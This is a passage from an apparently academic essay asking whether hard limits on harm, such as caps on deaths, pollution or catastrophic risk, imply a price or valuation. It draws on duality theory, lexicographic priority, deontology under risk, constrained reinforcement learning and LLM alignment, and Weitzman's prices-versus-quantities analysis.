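This is an instance of the Shapley-Folkman lemma. Roughly, the nonconvexities of many separate choices stop adding up once there are more choices than shared limits. Dey and Xu (2026), in *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems*, prove that when the separate problems are smooth enough, even the total gap shrinks to zero as their number grows. So a price should work well for a pollutant from thousands of factories, even if each factory faces lumpy choices.

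The lottery works badly for a single decision whose limit must hold in every outcome. If a country's only reservoir can absorb at most 7 units, the lottery has a 70 percent chance of ruining it, and there are no further draws to average out the harm. B is then the best option, and no price supports it.

A limit on a probability is a harder case. Suppose the options carry a 0, 6 and 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and the ceiling is 7 percent. Before the draw, the lottery carries a 7 percent chance and meets the ceiling, but the draw will probably select C, which exceeds it at 10 percent. Whether the lottery is allowed depends on whether the ceiling applies before or after the draw.

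### Harms that make a problem nonconvex

Economists have known since the early 1970s that harm itself tends to produce such cases. William Baumol and David Bradford argued in 1972 that a strong enough *externality*, meaning a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders, makes the set of things an economy can produce nonconvex. Baumol and Oates (2012) go further in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, a chapter from the 1988 edition of their book on environmental policy. They write that any harmful externality, however small, can make the set nonconvex if everything else in the economy is linear.

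In a hypothetical town, ten workers can each work at a steel mill or a laundry. Each mill worker makes a tonne of steel. Each laundry worker washes ten loads, minus one for every tonne of steel, because of the mill's smoke. With s tonnes of steel, the laundry washes (10 − s)² loads. The town can have 100 loads and no steel, or 10 tonnes of steel and no clean laundry. Splitting the workers equally gives 5 tonnes but only 25 loads, half the average of the two extremes.

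Suppose a load of laundry is worth $1 and a tonne of steel $18. If the council limits steel to 5 tonnes because of the smoke, the best lawful plan is to make all 5, and output is worth $115. A charge on steel can't produce this plan, whatever its level. If the charge is below $8 a tonne, the town does best by making only steel, and if it is above $8, by making none. Prices can also keep a town from its most valuable plan if it changes output in small steps. If the town makes only laundry, the first tonne of steel lowers the value of its output from $100 to $99, although ten tonnes would be worth $180. Baumol and Oates warn of both problems. Society may have to choose among several local optima, and prices may direct it away from the best one. Taxes change where an economy ends up within its possibilities, but not the shape of those possibilities, which depends on technology.

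Another source of nonconvexity is the limit on how much victims can lose. Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, considered markets in which polluters buy permission from the people they harm. Suppose a laundry earns $100 and loses $10 for each unit of smoke. At 10 units it closes, and further smoke does it no harm. At any positive price for permission, the laundry would do best to close and sell an unlimited amount. At a price of zero it would sell none, so no price would lead it to agree to a moderate amount of smoke.

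Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, accept Starrett's result but blame the structure of the markets he assumed. They offer a model with explicit property rights in which the problem is not fundamental. *Externality, Convexity and Institutions* likewise denies that harmful externalities have any special connection with nonconvexity. This objection seems right about the unlimited sale of permissions, since a real regulator issues a fixed number, but it doesn't resolve the steel town example, where the problem arises in production. Murty (2010), in *Externalities and fundamental nonconvexities*, reconciles Starrett with his critics by distinguishing public goods and harms that people produce, such as pollution, from those they do not. For harmful by-products the nonconvexity remains, and a tax on pollution may not lead to an efficient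 outcome, but an arrangement that combines prices with quantities and requires unanimous agreement does lead to one.

### Thresholds

Shallow lakes are the best-studied example of a harm that jumps. Rain washes phosphorus from fertilizer into the lake, where it feeds algae. The algae cloud the water, so the plants on the bottom die for lack of light. Those plants sheltered the tiny animals that eat algae, so the algae multiply further. At some point the lake flips from clear to murky, and a small cut in fertilizer won't make it clear again.

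Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000) built an economic model of this in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*. Farming brings a benefit of ln a, where a is the inflow of phosphorus, and the lake suffers damage of cx², where x is the phosphorus in the water and c is the weight people give to the lake. With c = 1, the best inflow is 0.1. The lake turns murky at an inflow of 0.1021, and the inflow then has to fall to 0.0898 before the water clears. For lower values of c, a second local optimum appears, with a murky lake and much more farming. When c falls to about 0.36, this second optimum becomes the better one, so the best plan jumps to it.

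Suppose that farmers who ignore their effect on the lake pay a fixed price for phosphorus. Their marginal benefit from an inflow of a is 1/a, so a price of 10 leads them to the ideal inflow of 0.1. If fertilizer becomes 3 percent more valuable, the inflow rises to 0.103 at the same price, and the lake flips. To clear the water, the authorities must raise the price to about 11.5 before they can lower it to 10.3. A limit of 0.1 would have kept the lake clear, provided that the threshold is where people think it is.

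Mäler and colleagues found a further problem with a constant tax when many communities share a lake. With two communities, a tax set for the clear lake leads to that state whether the lake starts clear or murky. With 100, the lake can also settle in a second state with almost three times as much phosphorus in the water. A limit on inflow has a similar weakness, because an inflow of 0.1 leaves the lake in whichever state it was already in. A limit meant to protect or restore the lake would have to apply to the phosphorus in the water itself.

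Thresholds also make valuations hard to infer from limits. In *Shallow lake economics run deep* (Wagener, 2013), the marginal damage in a clear lake rises without bound as the inflow approaches the threshold, so the best inflow tends to lie just below it, almost regardless of how much people care about the lake. In the lake model of Mäler and colleagues, a planner who gives the lake a weight of c = 0.4 would choose an inflow of about 0.1015, and one who gives it five times that weight, c = 2, would choose about 0.096. The shadow prices of their limits are nearly the same, at 9.9 and 10.4.

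A sudden jump in damage leaves an even wider range. Suppose a lake is clear up to 100 tonnes of fertilizer a year and ruined beyond that, and farmers without a limit would use 140 tonnes. The 101st tonne is worth about $1 million to them, the 140th almost nothing, and the extra 40 tonnes about $20 million in total. A town would stop at 100 tonnes whether it valued the clear lake at $21 million a year or $2 billion, and the shadow price would be about $1 million a tonne in both cases. The town that values the lake at $2 billion would also keep its limit if fertilizer became fifty times as valuable, so every shadow price from $1 million to $50 million a tonne is compatible with that valuation.

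This weakens the cost-change test, which identifies a limit-keeper by harm that stays the same when costs change. If the benefits of farming double in the model of Mäler and colleagues, a planner who weighs costs against benefits raises the inflow only from 0.1 to 0.1012. An observer would find it very hard to distinguish that planner from one who keeps to a limit on principle.

### Prices that rise with the harm

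One reply is that the correspondence fails because the price is constant, and that a more flexible charge restores it. In the three-option example, a charge of a tenth of the square of the harm works. The charge on B is 3.6, an average of 0.6 a unit, which is low enough for B to beat A. C causes 4 more units of harm than B, and the charge on those units averages 1.6 each, which is high enough for B to beat C.

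Neussel and Stein (2026), in *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*, study such changes of scale in general. They call an option *supported* if some set of constant weights selects it. Replacing each quantity with a convex, increasing function of it keeps every supported option supported and can make others supported. When the list of options is finite and all quantities are positive, raising them to a high enough power makes an option supported whenever no other is at least as good in all respects and better in one. But working out how high the power must be takes about as much effort as finding all such options directly.

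A fine on harm above the limit, like the one in the coal country, also works. C exceeds the limit of 7 by 3 units, so any fine above 2 a unit makes B the best choice. If the limit were 9, the government would still choose B, but the fine would have to exceed 6, because C would be only 1 unit over. The fine needed depends on where the limit is, so it can hardly measure how bad the harm is.

These replies show that some schedule of charges can lead to B. They give less support to the claim that a limit reveals a valuation, because many schedules lead to B and the choice of B does not show which of them, if any, the government had in mind.

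### Constrained reinforcement learning

Machine learning offers a stronger reply. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the constrained version, the program must also keep another quantity, such as damage or energy use, within a limit. This problem is not convex, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that it has no duality gap.

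Their proof uses how often a policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are a weighted average of theirs. Reward and harm are both linear in these frequencies, so the third policy gets the same weighted average of both. This is the lottery between A and C again, spread over time. Because policies can be averaged this way, the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit. Together with Slater's condition, this closes the duality gap.

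The theorem therefore needs four assumptions:

- Rewards and harms are bounded.
- Some policy meets every limit with room to spare.
- Each limit applies to an expected total, discounted over time.
- The program may use any randomized policy.

The third and fourth assumptions rule out the reservoir case. The limit there applies to every outcome rather than to an expected total, and the program may not randomize.

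Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly, and Paternain and colleagues show that this reopens the gap. The gap is at most proportional to the network's error, and this bound grows as the program gives more weight to the distant future. In their experiment, a program had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability, and the gap widened as they made the representation coarser. They also concede that commonly used networks often output only a distribution's mean, or its mean and variance, which is not enough for the theorem.

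A zero gap does not guarantee that a price selects the right policy. In the three-option example, A and C tie at a price of 1, so a program given this price has no reason to choose C exactly 70 percent of the time. It could choose C every time and cause 10 units of harm. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses this limitation of learning from fixed weights, while accepting that the gap is zero.

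The result also depends on knowing how the world responds to actions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which one probability is known only to lie within a range and the program is judged by the worst case. The example has a duality gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single number.

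### Language models trained under a limit

Safe RLHF, a method for training language models on human judgments of their responses, scores helpfulness and harmfulness separately and maximizes helpfulness under a limit on harmfulness. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that the original aim is to keep the model's outputs within the limit, but many methods relax this to a limit on expected harm, which is easier to work with. A model can then meet the limit on average while some of its responses far exceed it.

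This change makes the mathematics easier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) treats the model as a free choice of probabilities over responses, which makes the problem convex. Strong duality then holds under a regularity condition, and the search is only for a single multiplier. The method also penalizes the model for differing from a reference model, so each multiplier selects one set of probabilities, which removes the ties.

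*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that a large network may be unable to reach the ideal probabilities, and that training which adjusts the model and the multiplier (the price) in turn can oscillate. In the three-option example, the program chooses C while the price is below 1, which exceeds the limit by 3, so the price rises. Once the price is above 1, the program chooses A, which is 7 below the limit, so the price falls. Over a long run it chooses C 70 percent of the time and meets the limit on average, but when training stops, the final program chooses either A or C. The paper proposes updates that damp these oscillations.

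*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also objects that the usual method guarantees the limit only on average over training, and that nobody can average the parameters of a large model. The paper replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when expected harm exceeds the limit. Even this penalty would be zero for the lottery between A and C, whose expected harm is exactly 7. The paper acknowledges that its limit holds in expectation and not for each response. Enforcing the limit on every response would mean optimizing against the worst possible response, which the paper considers too brittle.

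## Theory: limits that take priority over every other good

In the coal country, a price of $20 million a death leads to the same coal use as a limit of 5,000 deaths, so the limit can be read as implying that valuation. Members of parliament might still object that they put lives before money and would never trade one for the other. Economists call such a ranking *lexicographic*, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Someone with this ranking compares plans by the number of deaths and considers money only to break ties.

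### Preferences without a utility function

Economists usually represent preferences with a utility function, which gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options. In 1954 Gérard Debreu proved that lexicographic preferences have no such function when the goods vary continuously. Suppose a planner cares first about the chance of a catastrophe, which can be any number between 0 and 1, and only then about money. If a utility function represented this ranking, three things would follow:

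1. At every chance of catastrophe, $2 billion is better than $1 billion, so there is a gap between their utilities. Every gap contains at least one fraction, which we can use as a label for that chance.
2. A lower chance with $1 billion is better than a higher chance with $2 billion. The gap for the lower chance therefore lies wholly above the gap for the higher one, and their labels differ.
3. Every number between 0 and 1 then has a fraction to itself. But Georg Cantor had proved in the nineteenth century that there are more such numbers than fractions, so the utility function cannot exist.

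Some finance textbooks wrongly assert that anyone who can rank all options consistently has a utility function, as Varma (1989) complained in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*. The planner's ranking is consistent, but it has no rate of exchange, because the planner is never indifferent between a little more risk and some sum of money.

The proof fails for deaths because they come in whole numbers. For d deaths and b billion dollars, the function −d + b/(1 + b) gives the lexicographic ranking. Its second term never reaches 1, so no amount of money makes up for a death. An analyst could calculate a price of life from the slope of this function, but that price would be meaningless because −d + b/(2 + b) gives the same ranking with a different slope.

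### Strict priority and threshold priority

People who say that lives come first may mean either of two rankings. Under *strict priority*, a plan with fewer deaths is always better, no matter how much benefit is lost. A parliament with this ranking would ban coal. Under *threshold priority*, parliament first gets deaths down to the limit, then treats all plans within the limit as equally safe and picks the one with the largest benefits. With a limit of 5,000 deaths, it burns 5 units of coal, as in the constrained problem.

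The classic accounts of priority are closer to the threshold kind. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in 1954 that wants form a hierarchy and that satisfying one cannot substitute for satisfying another, since bread does not help someone dying of thirst. But people can have enough water, and then they turn to the next want. John Rawls, who coined the term *lexical priority*, put equal basic liberties ahead of social and economic gains in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He saw that if the first principle could never be fully satisfied, the later ones would never apply, and he thought liberty could come first because a society can secure it. Even so, Lee-Stronach (2018) notes in *Morality Under Risk* that Rawls regarded such priorities only as a useful approximation.

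Three parliaments could all be living with 5,000 deaths a year, the second because it has no way to reduce them further. They would respond very differently to offers of money:

| Ranking | Most it would pay to avoid the 5,000th death | Least it would accept to allow a 5,001st |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $20 million a death | $20 million | $20 million |
| Strict priority | Everything it has | No sum is enough |
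| Threshold priority at 5,000 | Nothing | No sum is enough |

For the parliament with threshold priority, the shadow price is still $20 million, and it is a true cost. It is not the parliament's valuation of a death, because the parliament would not exchange any death, on either side of the limit, for about $20 million. The cost-change test would identify this parliament as a limit-keeper.

Threshold priority and constrained optimization differ when no option meets the limit. Suppose underground coal fires kill 6,000 people a year whatever parliament does. A limit of 5,000 deaths then can't be met, and the constrained problem has no solution. Someone with threshold priority would still want to get as close to 5,000 as possible, whatever the loss of other goods, and would therefore act like someone with strict priority until deaths were back within the limit. This seems the more sensible reading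 of a hard limit. Lee-Stronach gives the example of someone who must play Russian roulette on another person with either five bullets or six. Both options are wrong, but a rule that merely forbids both gives no reason to choose five.

### Side constraints and incommensurable goods

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) proposes a different kind of absolute rule. Nozick treated rights as *side constraints*, which limit what each agent may do even when breaking them would reduce violations overall. A government that instead treated rights as a goal would try to minimize the number of violations, and might violate one person's rights to prevent five other violations. A limit on total deaths is not a side constraint, because an official could respect it by causing one death to prevent two. Nozick was also less than firm about whether rights hold in catastrophes. *Lexical Priority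 and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) lists him among the absolutists but points to a footnote in which he nearly retracts that position.

Other philosophers deny that lives and money have a common measure. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The sign of this is that a small improvement to one option does not settle the choice. Someone torn between careers in law and music may still be torn after the law firm adds $1,000 to the salary. If the two careers had been equally good, the extra money would have made law the better option. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, such as loving, respecting or using them, and that a price suits only some of these.

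Incommensurability, which is easily confused with priority, leaves some pairs of options unranked, whereas a lexicographic ranking compares every pair. A parliament that finds lives and money incommensurable might think limits of 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 deaths are all defensible and none is best. It could then choose 5,000 simply because it needs a number. From that choice, an analyst could infer at most a wide range of prices within which parliament has no view.

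### A difference of one in a million

Strict priority becomes hard to defend once the harm is only possible. Suppose a government must choose between two programmes:

- Option A carries a 1.0000 percent chance of catastrophe and yields $100 billion.
- Option B carries a 0.9999 percent chance and yields $1 billion.

A strict priority rule selects B. This gives up $99 billion to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, which amounts to at least $99 quadrillion per catastrophe avoided. The rule would still select B if A yielded a thousand times more. Nobody can estimate such chances to four decimal places, so in practice the choice would depend on noise in the estimates.

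Giving catastrophe strict priority differs from assigning it an infinite loss. One percent of an infinite loss is infinite, and so is 0.9999 percent of it, so A and B would tie. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* illustrates how odd this is with a doctor who has three drugs for a deadly disease. The drugs have a 20 percent, a 1 percent and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. If death is an infinite loss, the doctor may prescribe any of them. The usual remedy is to keep two separate scales, one for lives and one for everything else. The doctor then compares expected deaths first and picks the safest drug, but the government still picks B.

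Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out such a ranking with its *continuity axiom*. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst must be as good as the middle one. This implies that a small enough chance of a death is worth accepting to cure a headache. Many people find this repugnant, but Smith observes that many would also drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, even though they might kill someone on the way.

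One possible fix is to ignore very small differences in risk, as in a rule that the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1969, but this can make preferences circular. Suppose the government ignores differences below 0.00015 percentage points. It now prefers A to B. It also prefers B to a third option, C, with a 0.9998 percent chance and half a billion dollars, because the difference in risk is again too small to count. But the difference between A and C is large enough to count, so it prefers C to A.

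Threshold priority avoids the circle. With a ceiling of 1 percent, both A and B comply, and the government takes A. If A's chance rises to 1.0001 percent, however, the government gives up $99 billion to avoid exceeding the ceiling by one in a million. A threshold confines the extreme sacrifice to options near the ceiling but doesn't eliminate it.

### When permitted risks add up

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used risk to argue against absolute rules in general. In their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each skier only by shooting him. Your moral theory lets you kill a skier who is doing this on purpose but absolutely forbids killing one who is unaware of the danger. You are not sure which kind each skier is. If you may shoot a skier whenever the chance that he is innocent is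 below 10 percent, and that chance is 9 percent for each skier independently, then you may shoot the first and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is about 17 percent, so it seems you may not shoot both.

Huemer extends the objection to every theory that gives one consideration lexical priority. Such a theory must say what to do when an act has only some chance of violating the rule, and he finds three possible answers:

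- The rule forbids any chance of a violation. Almost everything has some chance of breaking a forgotten promise or punishing an innocent person, so almost everything is forbidden.
- The rule forbids only certain violations. Hardly anything is certain, so the rule hardly ever applies.
- The rule forbids chances above a threshold. Each of two acts can then be permissible whether or not one does the other, while doing both is forbidden.

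The third answer is weakest when many acts are involved. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, 0.01 percent. After slightly more than 1,000 convictions, the chance that at least one innocent person has gone to prison exceeds 10 percent, and the courts would have to close. Defenders could apply the threshold to each person's total risk, so that what you may do now depends on what you have already done. Huemer objects that one jury might then need to be 95 percent sure of guilt and another 99 percent, because the second jury's members had previously convicted someone whose guilt was doubtful.

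That is absurd for juries but normal for pollution. If a country limits its total emissions, there may be room for either of two new airports but not both, and nobody thinks this a paradox. The difference is probably that a defendant has a claim to the same standard of proof as everyone else, whereas no airport has a claim to a particular tonne of carbon. So a hard limit on a total can survive the objection, provided it specifies which acts share the total and over what period. The period matters a great deal for risks, because a ceiling of 1 percent a year, if fully used, permits a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a century.

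### How defenders reply

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend a threshold against Jackson and Smith by counting risks separately for each person. Courts could then stay open, since each defendant faces only a small risk of wrongful punishment. Huemer answers with a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being innocent, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If no one may face more than a 10 percent risk, the rule favours destroying the city.

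Another reply is that absolute rules cover only what people intend, not deaths they cause as a side effect. Pilots who bomb a military target near civilians would then not break the rule, but the rule also wouldn't cover deaths from coal smoke. This restriction doesn't help with the skiers, because the shooter certainly intends to kill and is unsure only whether the victim is innocent.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to show that a probability threshold need not be arbitrary. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is better than any pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any boredom. If the chance that you promised is 50 percent or more, helping is at least as likely as the game to turn out at least as well as any given outcome, and for some outcomes it is more likely. Below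 50 percent, the game is more likely than helping to turn out at least as well as a good afternoon, so this argument no longer forbids going. The threshold of one half follows from a very weak principle of rationality. Tarsney concedes that it looks far too lax for a judge who is 51 percent sure of guilt, and treats it as a minimum to which absolutists may add stricter rules.

In the skier case, Tarsney holds that you face two separate choices, even if you could kill both skiers with one bullet, and that the rule applies to each choice individually. If you can only shoot both or neither, you face one choice, and the rule forbids shooting. He admits that this is very counterintuitive but thinks absolutists have to draw a strange line somewhere. If one person may run a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people, presumably a thousand people may each do so. Then perhaps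 one person may do it a thousand times, or all at once with a single button. These small steps lead to killing ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000.

Lee-Stronach keeps the two scales and adds a rule for ignoring remote possibilities. In one of his examples, an official considers raising the speed limit for driverless cars, which would please passengers but might endanger pedestrians. Raising the limit carries a 0.1 percent chance of a loss of 1,000 on the safety scale, and keeping it carries a 45 percent chance of a loss of 2. The expected losses are 1 and 0.9, so strict priority for safety requires keeping the old limit, however much passengers would enjoy the new one. If the official ignores possibilities with a probability below 1 percent, the loss of 1,000 no longer counts, and the official raises the limit.

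This may be reasonable for traffic, but it is a poor model for limits on catastrophe, because the outcome the official ignores is 500 times as bad as the one that still counts. The rule also depends on how one lists the possibilities, as Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory*. Smith imagines a friend with a headache and a pile of 10 million pills, one of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. If the chance of handing the friend the poisoned pill is small enough to ignore, then so is the chance of handing over any other particular pill, and no outcomes are left to consider. Smith suggests ignoring outcomes that would be abnormal, rather than those that are improbable. Picking the poisoned pill would be no more abnormal than picking any other, so the risk of poisoning would still count, and one should not give the friend a pill.

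The reply most relevant to implied valuations keeps strict priority under certainty but gives it up under risk. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can use ordinary expected utility theory, for example by putting an upper bound on the total value of lesser goods. Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 1 and b billion dollars are worth ½ × b/(100 + b), which is always less than ½. A government with these values would not accept a certain catastrophe, or even a 50 percent chance of one, for any sum. But it would choose A over B, because the extra money is worth about 0.245 and the extra risk lowers expected value by only 0.000001. With $100 billion in hand, it would pay about $800,000 to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, which implies a valuation of about $800 billion per catastrophe.

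So someone who sincerely refuses any sum for a certain disaster may still accept money for a small risk of it. Estimates of the value of a statistical life rely on this, since they come from the wages of workers who accept a small risk of death but would not sell their lives outright. The bound needs a justification. Smith objects that, applied to headaches, it makes one person's pain count for less because others are in pain too. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, answers that doing good has less moral value when it depends on doing wrong, as when a society secures its happiness by torturing a child. The bound is easier to accept for money, since most economists already think an extra dollar matters less to the rich.

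### Does choosing the threshold bring the trade-off back?

People with threshold priority refuse to trade at the limit, but someone had to choose that limit. If parliament put lives first but set the limit at 5,000 deaths rather than zero, the natural explanation is that zero would have cost too much, in which case parliament weighed lives against money when it set the limit. Tarsney faces a similar problem. It is intuitive that a rule should be stricter when a violation would be more serious as well as when it is more likely, but a theory that combines seriousness and probability is close to weighing them. Huemer thinks absolutists should give rights a very large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability of a violation.

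Defenders of hard limits can answer that some thresholds come from the protected good itself. Lee-Stronach would set the cut-off for ignoring remote possibilities at the level that best serves public safety, and would use passenger satisfaction only to break ties. An official who investigated every far-fetched danger would have less time for real ones, so this cut-off weighs lives against other lives. That reasoning explains why an official might overlook some risks, but not why parliament would knowingly permit 5,000 deaths when it could have fewer. To explain that, the harm would have to change its character at the limit, as thirst does when someone has had enough water. The German council of 1995 at least looked for such a point in the history of the climate.

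Even where cost influenced the choice, the shadow price may not be the figure that parliament considered. Suppose parliament chose a limit of 5,000 deaths over one of 4,000 because the stricter limit would have cost another $22 billion. It then judged that saving those 1,000 lives was not worth $22 million each. That judgment is a valuation, though only an upper bound, and it holds even if parliament later refuses every offer to reopen the limit. A parliament that chose 5,000 because its hospitals could treat everyone up to that point made no such judgment, although the coal burners would face the same shadow price of $20 million per death.

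## Theory: limits set under uncertainty

Unlike the coal country's parliament, people who set real limits are usually unsure how much an activity is worth and how much harm it does. Suppose for now that they know the probabilities. A limit and a price that would have the same effect under certainty still have different effects, because someone has to choose between them before the costs are clear. Weitzman's 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities* works out which does better on average.

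### Prices and quantities

Weitzman's regulator announces either a limit or a charge and cannot revise it for some time. Firms then find out what avoiding harm really costs, and respond. If q is the number of deaths avoided, the comparison depends on three quantities:

- σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, a measure of how far it may turn out above or below the expected figure.
- C″ is the slope of the marginal cost. It is positive, because each further death costs more to avoid.
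- B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit. It is negative if avoiding a death is worth less when fewer people are dying.

The best limit is the point where expected marginal benefit equals expected marginal cost, and the best charge is the marginal cost expected there. The comparison then goes as follows:

1. The marginal cost turns out to be higher than expected by α at every level.
2. Under the limit, firms avoid as many deaths as planned. Under the charge, they cut back until the marginal cost equals the charge again, so they avoid α/C″ fewer.
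3. The last death avoided under the limit now costs α more than it is worth, so the cutback starts by gaining α per death. This gain shrinks by C″ − B″ with each further death. The total is α(α/C″) − ½(C″ − B″)(α/C″)², which simplifies to α²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).
4. The same expression holds when costs turn out lower than expected. Since α² averages σ², the advantage of a price over a limit is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

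In the coal country C″ is 4, because avoiding another thousand deaths raises the marginal cost by $4 million a death. Suppose the marginal cost may turn out $8 million higher or lower than expected, with equal chances, so σ² is 64. Parliament can set a limit of 5,000 deaths or a charge of $20 million a death.

| Costs turn out | Deaths under the limit | Marginal cost under the limit | Deaths under the charge | Marginal cost under the charge |
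|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | $28 million | 7,000 | $20 million |
| Low | 5,000 | $12 million | 3,000 | $20 million |

If every death avoided is worth $20 million, B″ is zero and the charge is better than the limit by an average of $8 billion a year. Under the limit, the country must spend an average of $24 million to avoid each of 2,000 deaths when costs are high. When costs are low, the country fails to avoid 2,000 deaths that it could have avoided for an average of $16 million each.

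If the value of avoiding a death rises by $8 million for every extra thousand deaths, B″ is −8 and the limit is better than the charge by $8 billion a year. When costs are high, the charge would let deaths rise to 7,000. On average, each of the extra 2,000 deaths would cause $28 million of damage and save $24 million in costs. The official from the earlier example, whose valuation rises by $4 million per thousand deaths, would be indifferent between the limit and the charge.

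This makes a shadow price harder to interpret. Parliament based its limit on a valuation of $20 million, but an analyst who calculates the shadow price afterwards will find $28 million or $12 million.

Policymakers' choice of a limit over a price is weak evidence that they think harm gets worse faster than the cost of avoiding it rises, because there are many other reasons to prefer a limit. Weitzman mentions legal and political reasons, and the difficulty of measurement. For instance, nobody can meter what seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

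Uncertainty about the benefits enters the formula only if it is correlated with the costs. The case for limits is stronger if avoiding harm tends to be most valuable when it is most expensive, or if the regulator is unsure how steeply costs rise. The case for prices is stronger when there are many firms with independent costs, since a single price leads the firms with the lowest costs to make most of the reductions. Weitzman (2019) found that the same comparison of slopes holds for each of several jurisdictions that pollute one another, if their uncertainties are independent.

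Prices can also fail more badly than limits. If marginal costs are nearly flat, a small error in the price produces a huge error in the quantity. Weitzman thought planners would therefore often choose limits to avoid "very bad planning mistakes". For example, if a rescue operation needs a certain number of aircraft, relying on a price for flights would be reckless because too few might turn up.

### Limits on a probability

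Some limits apply to the chance of a harm. A safety rule might allow at most a 1 percent chance in any year that a dam bursts and kills more than 1,000 people. The shadow price of this limit is a price on exceeding 1,000 deaths, and it is the same however many more people die.

Suppose that reducing the annual chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would cost $30 million a year, or $30 billion per disaster avoided. That is $20 million per death avoided if the dam stands above a small town and its failure would kill 1,500 people, but $200,000 if it stands above a city and would kill 150,000. Because the same rule applies in both places, the difference doesn't show that the people who set it value lives in towns a hundred times as highly as lives in cities.

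This rule also gives the city dam's owner no reason to pay for sirens that would reduce the death toll from 150,000 to 2,000, because both tolls are above the threshold. A limit on expected deaths, or on the average toll in the worst 1 percent of years, would give the owner a reason.

### A $10 billion measure

Often there are no reliable probabilities. Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on a measure that would avert somewhere between 100 and 10,000 expected deaths, depending on which expert is right. The implied price is then between $1 million and $100 million per death averted. Averaging the two estimates of deaths averted does not help much, because the ordinary average gives a price of about $2 million and the geometric average gives $10 million.

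As with any yes-or-no decision, adopting the measure gives only a lower bound on the government's valuation. On the most optimistic estimate, that bound is $1 million a death. An analyst could infer $100 million or more only by knowing that the government wanted the measure to be worthwhile on the most pessimistic estimate. The analyst therefore needs a theory of how the government deals with uncertainty.

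In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a theory in which people have *incomplete preferences*. They consider one option better than another only if it is better under every probability they take seriously, and otherwise they stay with what they have. A government that values a death avoided at $5 million might put the benefit of a measure anywhere between $500 million and $50 billion, depending on which of those probabilities it uses. If the measure cost $10 billion, the government would not adopt it, but it would not repeal it either if it were already in force.

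The same theory gives a range of acceptable limits. Suppose that the coal country values a death at $5 million but knows only that a unit of coal kills between 1,000 and 6,000 people. Any price from $5 billion to $30 billion a unit is then defensible, and so is any limit from 2.5 to 8.75 units of coal. If the country already has a limit of 5 units, with a shadow price of $20 billion a unit, it has no reason to change that limit unless coal becomes more than one and a half times as valuable or loses more than three quarters of its value. The country could therefore easily look like a limit-keeper in the cost-change test.

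### Rules that need no single probability

Other rules always select an option. *Maxmin* chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. *Minimax regret* looks at how much worse each option might turn out than the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option for which this loss is smallest at its largest. The coal country's choices would be these:

| Rule | Coal burned | Marginal value of coal | Net benefit if a unit kills 1,000 | Net benefit if a unit kills 6,000 |
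|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the lowest estimate | 8.75 units | $5 billion | $153 billion | −$66 billion |
| Minimax regret | about 5.6 units | $17.5 billion | $134 billion | −$7 billion |
| Maxmin | 2.5 units | $30 billion | $75 billion | $12.5 billion |

All three rows assume the same valuation of $5 million a death. But if coal turns out to kill 1,000 people a unit, an analyst who studies the maxmin limit will calculate a shadow price of $30 million a death. The country would appear to value life six times as highly as it does, because its caution about the science would look like a higher valuation.

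In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) lists several rules for decisions without known probabilities. He notes that these rules are rejected by strict followers of expected utility theory, who believe that a rational person must have some probability even without any evidence. A more practical objection is that the results depend on the ends of the range of estimates. If one more expert thought a unit of coal might kill 8,000 people, the maxmin country would stop burning coal. So these rules replace a dispute over probabilities with one over which estimates to include, and that dispute is worst for catastrophes, where the range may have no obvious upper end.

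### The dismal theorem

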